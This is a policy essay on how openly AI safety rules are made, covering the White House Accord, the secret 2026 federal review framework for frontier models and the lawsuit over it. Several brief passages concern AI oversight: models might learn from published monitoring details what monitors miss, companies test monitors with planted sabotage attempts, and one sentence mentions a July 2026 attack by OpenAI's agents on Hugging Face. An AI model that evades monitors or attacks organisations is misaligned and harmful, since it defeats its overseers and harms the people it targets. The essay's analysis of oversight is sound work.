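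The clearest case of a developer inviting comments on its rules is OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave but doesn't cover when a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI published a first draft in May 2024 and took public feedback for two weeks. In August 2025, it reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people about the document and on the changes it had made as a result. This shows that a developer can consult the public about its rules without halting its work, and a framework that changes once or twice a year would be easier to consult on than a product that changes monthly.

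### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each signatory agreed to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee this work.

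The Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results. The board committee will "oversee and receive reports from" the internal teams and the auditors, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The signatories also agreed to meet and "establish standards and best practices", but they don't have to publish those either. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. An auditor could therefore check a company against a standard that outsiders have never seen and report the result only to that company's directors.

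The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). It gained some deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. Reuters, citing a White House statement, reported that the companies would form their internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

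Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), thought the meeting gave the agreement more weight. Deadlines make it easier to notice when a company has done nothing. But announcing a process is the only milestone that clearly calls for a public statement, and a company could meet every deadline without revealing what its auditor found.

Companies that set standards privately also take a legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the joint meetings could raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over developers' alleged coordination to slow the pace of AI. If the signatories published their drafts, it would be easier to tell a safety standard from an agreement among competitors to hold back their products.

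State law could supply some of what the Accord lacks. A signatory that wrote its new controls into its California framework would have to follow them, and Illinois will require large developers to publish redacted audits from 2028. Those duties may not last, because the Trump administration wants Congress to override state laws on AI development. If Congress replaced those laws with only the Accord's terms, the public might see fewer documents even if companies had more auditors.

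### Evidence before standards

Four days before the signing, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had argued that audits were the wrong place to start. She thinks that reducing the risk of people losing control of AI systems to an acceptable level will probably take technical standards that apply to every developer. To write those standards, people need to know how large the risk is now, what each company does about it and how well that works. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says companies' public claims don't cover all the important questions and are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove, so an auditor who checks them won't learn much.

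She would rather have companies and outside investigators produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Competitors could then copy safeguards that work, which is hard to do privately because sharing details with a rival is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

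Developers have reasons for keeping some of this evidence private. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly, it said, to protect its competitive advantage. Publishing how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. Published details of how it monitors its models could also end up in the training data of later models, which might then learn what the monitors miss.

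SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessment results but doesn't specify how thorough the assessments must be, so a company that expects bad publicity may run fewer or easier tests. Requiring specific tests would help, but choosing which ones to require takes the evidence Cotra says is missing.

The strength of these reasons against her argument depends on what the evidence is for. An outside scientist can often evaluate a safeguard with less engineering detail than a competitor would need to reproduce it, and that detail is what companies have most reason to protect. If a company plants fake sabotage attempts to test its monitoring, it can report how many it planted, how it designed them and how many the monitor missed, without publishing the monitor's code. Cotra accepts limits of this kind. METR's own report on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on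 the AI company Hugging Face described its methods but didn't include its prompts or code.

Her case is strongest for standards that set a number, such as how often a monitor may fail. But regulators can require companies to report incidents, keep records and protect whistleblowers before anybody has settled how to measure the risk, and those duties will produce some of the evidence.

### How to judge a published framework

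A reader can check most of the following with the company's website, a web archive and an hour or two:

1. **Date.** Find out when the current version took effect and when the company published it, then compare both dates with its model releases. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 to exclude some threats from its own insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The timing doesn't prove that the change was wrong, but it is a reason to read the explanation closely. Check as well whether this is the framework the company must legally follow or a voluntary policy.
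2. **Version history.** Compare the old and new texts line by line, as with an agency's proposed and final rules, and save a copy of each version. SB 53 requires a company to publish the modified framework, but not to keep the old one online.
3. **Reasons for change.** A good justification names the specific requirement that changed, states whether the company loosened or tightened it, and explains what new information led to the change. "To reflect our evolving understanding" would fit any amendment at all.
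4. **Redactions.** The company should show where it removed something, what kind of information it was and which legal ground it relies on. As with a government's rules, a missing threshold is much harder to justify than a missing attack prompt.
5. **Evidence.** Pick one recent model and try to follow the decision to release it, from the threshold to the test, the result and the safeguard. If outside evaluators took part, look for how long they had, what access they got, and whether the company could veto what they published.

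## Judging a live case: the unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier models

Only the government and a few companies could run those checks on the 2026 federal review framework, because nobody else has the text. Outsiders have the executive order behind it, what people briefed on it have told reporters, and an outline of the records the government refuses to release. These sources are enough to judge how the government has handled disclosure, but not whether the framework is any good.

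### What the order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a change of direction for an administration that had revoked Biden's AI order on its first day. According to a law firm's commentary on Mondaq, the order was a response to a new generation of models that could find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

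In section 3 of the order, which the White House published in full, Trump gave a group of departments 60 days to produce a classified cyber test and threshold, and a voluntary framework. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, uses the test and threshold to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early. The early access is meant partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

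The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have it to themselves. A developer that followed every step could therefore wait well over a month before selling the model to everyone else.

Trump also wrote that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model. Under a standard closing clause, the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. If a review ran past 30 days, the developer would have to rely on whatever agreement it had signed with the reviewers.

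The same order created a clearinghouse through which AI companies and the government find software flaws and distribute fixes. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE but did not say which companies had joined.

### From the deadline to the refusal

The departments finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, according to an official quoted in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

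On 4 August, White House staff met companies to go over the framework. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that there was no plan to publish it and that only companies in the process would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies briefed. Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the secrecy "baffling".

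On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the text of the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Ten days later, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the government to release the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month.

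Courts have set such deadlines before. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) cites a 2006 order about records on the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping, which Congress was then holding hearings on. But such an order only makes an agency answer sooner, and the agency can still withhold records that fall under an exemption.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. The signatories accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

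The government then released 132 heavily redacted pages. The AI critic Gary Marcus announced the release on 15 September under the headline *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), with the subtitle "Very partly". The same day, the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes.

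On 30 October the government withheld everything it had found under the narrower request, which came to 30 records and 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as a refusal despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the contents of the government's index:

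| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index contained nothing on the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although the narrowed request covered them. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

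### Whether it is a rule

The framework is a safety rule in the broad sense, because it governs how a developer hands over a model and who gets to use it first. Its legal category is harder to settle, because it combines different kinds of decision. The seven-page text is probably guidance or a procedural rule, as long as developers can freely decline. The NSA's threshold resembles one set by regulation, although crossing it may have no legal effect on a developer that does not take part. The messages clearing particular partners are more like orders, because they are decisions about individual organisations.

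Whether the APA applies also depends on who adopted the framework. Trump told the departments to design it. If they also approved the final version, the APA may require them to publish it, even though they probably didn't have to take comments. If Trump adopted it himself, the APA doesn't apply. In the October letter, the government relied partly on the presidential communications privilege, so it may be planning to treat the framework as the President's own document.

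That privilege has limits. In 2013, a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on global development that officials had circulated widely and were expected to follow. The judge objected to governing by "secret law". Protect Democracy could make the same argument about the framework, but it would succeed only if the text isn't properly classified.

The government produced a strange choice of record on its legal authority, a draft of an executive order from nine days before Trump signed the final one. The draft includes a discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. There may be no separate legal opinion, because the government doesn't need a special statute to ask a company for voluntary help, though it would need one to require anything. The government could say in a paragraph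 whether it thinks it is asking or requiring, without revealing any legal advice.

### Whether a developer can say no

The framework can be called voluntary because Trump said there was no licensing requirement, and nobody has reported a penalty for refusing a review. The Congressional Research Service also treated refusal as a real possibility, warning that the scheme could have gaps if major developers declined to participate.

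The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Protect Democracy's brief cites Commerce's June letter to Anthropic, which came ten days after Trump signed the order. Later that month, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to government-vetted partners at the government's request, without any public order.

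Any developer deciding whether to join would remember what happened to Anthropic. But that episode doesn't show what would happen to a company that declined a review before any danger had come up, because the letter came before the framework existed and the dispute behind it was about a jailbreak.

Anthropic may be less free than its competitors to leave the framework. If its June promise to work with the government on future models covers the framework, it could face a licence requirement again if it leaves.

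The dates in the index also suggest that officials were already deciding which organisations could get early access to a model while the departments were still writing the procedure. The first message about trusted partners is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework.

Joining also seems more burdensome than a reader of the order would expect. According to press reports cited by Protect Democracy, the developer's employees would have restricted access to the model during the review, and the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it. A developer that relied on its newest model to write software could lose weeks of work. The order mentions protection against insider risks but not that a company might have to limit its own staff's access.

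None of this proves a consequence as certain and serious as the one the D.C. Circuit found in *Chamber of Commerce*. The government could strengthen its position by stating publicly that refusing a review won't affect a company's federal contracts, export licences or treatment by regulators. If it can't promise that, it should tell developers before they decide whether to accept a review.

### Who had a say

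Trump told the departments to design the framework "with AI developers", so officials were supposed to consult at least some companies. There is little sign that they consulted anyone else. The meetings of 4 August came too late to count as consultation, because the text was already finished. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of them.

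That omission matters because the framework reportedly covers only closed-source models, whose developers don't release the weights, while the order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. A good argument for reviewing open models too is that a developer can't recall weights once people have downloaded them. But a small lab might not be able to afford to hold back a finished model for a month.

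The exclusion could also hurt the labs it exempts from review. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), smaller and open-source labs worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem "government-approved". An open-source developer might accept a delay in return for a review it could show to hospitals and banks. Officials could have asked about this without revealing how the NSA tests cyber skills.

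Outsiders would probably have noticed the vague definitions as well. A covered model reportedly has to be state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing told Fortune that officials hadn't clearly defined either term. Developers can ask the government whether a particular model is covered, which helps once they have built it but doesn't help them predict the answer while they are planning it.

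Comments might also have improved the timing of reviews. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Tests on a nearly finished model better reflect what people will use, but they leave little time to fix serious problems. An outside tester might have suggested a short early review followed by a second one before launch.

Even without full notice and comment, the departments could have published a short outline in June and taken comments for three weeks. They could also have published the finished text in August and revised it as comments came in. Neither step would have stopped them from reviewing models in the meantime.

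### From "unclassified" to "grave damage"

When Axios asked about the framework in early August, an unnamed White House official said that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". But on 30 October, the government invoked the exemption for classified information and claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

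These statements don't necessarily conflict. The official said "things" and may not have meant the whole text, or a few sentences of the framework may refer to the classified benchmarks. Somebody may also have classified the document later. Obama's 2009 order on classification lets officials classify a document after receiving a FOIA request for it, but a very senior official must direct the decision, and they must decide on each document separately. Those conditions apply if officials classified the framework after receiving the request that Protect Democracy sent on 7 August.

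Protect Democracy argued in September that Trump's order calls for only the benchmarking to be classified. That is a fair reading, but Trump didn't forbid officials to classify the rest. The August briefing is better evidence of whether the framework was classified, because officials can normally share classified information only with people who have a clearance and need to know it. If company staff without clearances read the framework on 4 August, either it wasn't classified then or officials mishandled it. But large developers do employ people with clearances, so the conclusion depends on who attended and what they saw.

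The government's phrase "grave damage" is also puzzling, because it doesn't quite match any of the three classification levels in Obama's order. Those levels cover information whose release could cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage". The mismatch may only be careless drafting, but the government should be able to say which level it means.

A judge could resolve much of this quickly, because FOIA allows judges to read withheld records in private and this one is seven pages long. Officials must normally mark each paragraph of a classified document as classified or unclassified. The government would need another reason to withhold any unclassified paragraphs.

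The government's other reasons seem weaker for the framework itself. For Exemption 3, it relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. Officials wrote the framework for companies, so most of it is unlikely to qualify. A claim of internal deliberation under Exemption 5 is hard to reconcile with calling the text final and briefing companies on it.

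### Which parts the government could publish

The White House argued that parts of the evaluation needed to stay secret, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*. It is clearly right about the benchmark tasks, which developers could game and foreign governments could study if they were published.

The names of trusted partners are sensitive for two reasons. The government says it derived them from customer lists that developers had submitted in confidence, and competitors would like to see those lists. The names could also help thieves find somewhere to steal access to a powerful hacking model, since a small water company with early access might be an easier target than the developer.

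Officials could also argue that it is too early to publish the framework. They wrote it in 60 days and will probably change it after the first few reviews, so companies might plan around terms that won't last. But companies in the review process have to plan around those terms anyway. The government could date and number each version, as the EU code requires developers to do with their own frameworks.

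Treating each part separately would produce something like this:

| Part | Case for withholding it | What could be public |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks and exact cyber threshold | Strong | The kinds of skill tested, and when the threshold last changed |
| Definition of a covered model | Weak, apart from the threshold | The wording, including any exclusion of open models |
| Review procedure | Weak, apart from details of the secure facility | Who reviews a model, what they can ask for, and how a developer can dispute the result |
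| Names of trusted partners | Fairly strong before general release | The number in each sector, and whether any are foreign governments |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Weak | The full criteria |
| Result of each review | Strong while flaws remain unfixed | Whether the review was finished, and a short general finding |

The government told Protect Democracy that it couldn't reasonably separate any of the 60 pages for release. That claim is hard to believe about the framework. For example, the framework may repeat the order's promise that no licence is necessary, which has been public since June. Courts don't expect agencies to release meaningless scraps, but the definition and the procedure would be useful even without the benchmarks.

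There are reasons to publish a voluntary scheme even if it binds only companies that have seen it and agreed to it. A developer that officials haven't briefed can't decide whether to join, and the scheme also affects people who never had a choice. For example, a hospital that isn't a trusted partner may have to wait for a model that could find holes in its network, while hospitals that are partners can start fixing theirs.

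### Who can check the reviews

Suppose a developer announces that its new model has been through the federal review. Customers can't tell whether the reviewers found nothing, found a flaw that the developer fixed, or ran out of time. They may assume the government approved the model, although the order doesn't establish any form of approval.

Officials from several parts of the administration reportedly run the reviews together. That could bring in more expertise, but it makes it harder for Congress or an inspector general to know whom to question about a bad decision.

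The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director, according to an Associated Press report in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*. The centre would otherwise be an obvious source for a public account of the tests. It hired one director in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials said the staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

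Some critics fear that the White House could alter or bury the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to Trump might bring the centre more influence and money. It needs the money, since its annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But more money wouldn't make its findings easier to check unless it started publishing them again.

Private testing predates the 2026 framework. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major models before and after release, and the Congressional Research Service notes that these didn't provide for public transparency either. Under the framework, though, the public can't see the review procedure or the criteria for choosing which organisations get a model first.

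The White House Accord promises outside auditors, but nobody has asked them to check whether government reviewers treated the companies consistently. In CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House describes the auditors' job as monitoring the safety of the companies' models.

Congress is better placed to judge a live case because a committee could read the framework in closed session, compare it with the messages to AI labs, and ask why officials cleared some partners and not others. The signatories of the September letter sent copies to the leaders of both parties in each chamber, arguing that legislators needed the framework while writing their own AI rules. A committee that found a problem might not be able to describe it in public, but it could change the law or withhold funding.

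### Demonstrated harm and predicted harm

The clearest harm so far is to oversight. Reporters have had to rely on anonymous descriptions of the framework, and nobody can check them against the text. Officials cleared trusted partners for at least twelve weeks without publishing any criteria. The companies they briefed in August learned things that uninvited competitors didn't, which gave them an advantage, even if it turns out to be small.

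Protect Democracy also warned that the records would lose much of their value if they came too late. Its case page lists sworn statements from a California state senator, a startup investor, the founder of a legal software company and the editor of a technology policy site, among others. The group did not get the records by the date it wanted, and a month after that date the government refused to provide them. Nobody can say whether earlier release would have changed a vote or an investment.

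The evidence of favouritism is much weaker. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies give to his political causes, and says that AI companies are among them. The request raises favouritism as a concern but doesn't identify any developer that got a faster review or a better list of partners in return for a donation. The secrecy would make such a case hard to find, so the lack of a known example isn't very reassuring, though it isn't evidence of favouritism either.

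Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories also predict that the secrecy will entrench the largest developers and erode public trust. Entrenchment is plausible, since customers may come to expect reviewed models and officials have briefed mainly large companies. Sales figures or contract terms could eventually show whether it happens. The loss of trust is less certain, because in experiments on other government decisions, openness has sometimes lowered trust. The trust prediction also concerns only whether people see the framework as legitimate, and the case for publishing the rules doesn't depend on people liking them.

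The government's "grave damage" is a prediction too. Officials shouldn't have to wait for an attack before protecting a test, but they should be able to explain in general terms how someone could misuse the definition of a covered model or the criteria for choosing partners. Without such an explanation, the known damage to oversight is a good enough reason to publish those parts, though not the benchmarks.

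GAO could investigate much of the dispute over favouritism without making any sensitive record public. The government could give it a list of every model submitted, with the length of each review, the partners the developer proposed and the ones officials rejected. If reviewers took five days over one company's model and thirty over a competitor's similar model, GAO could ask them why.
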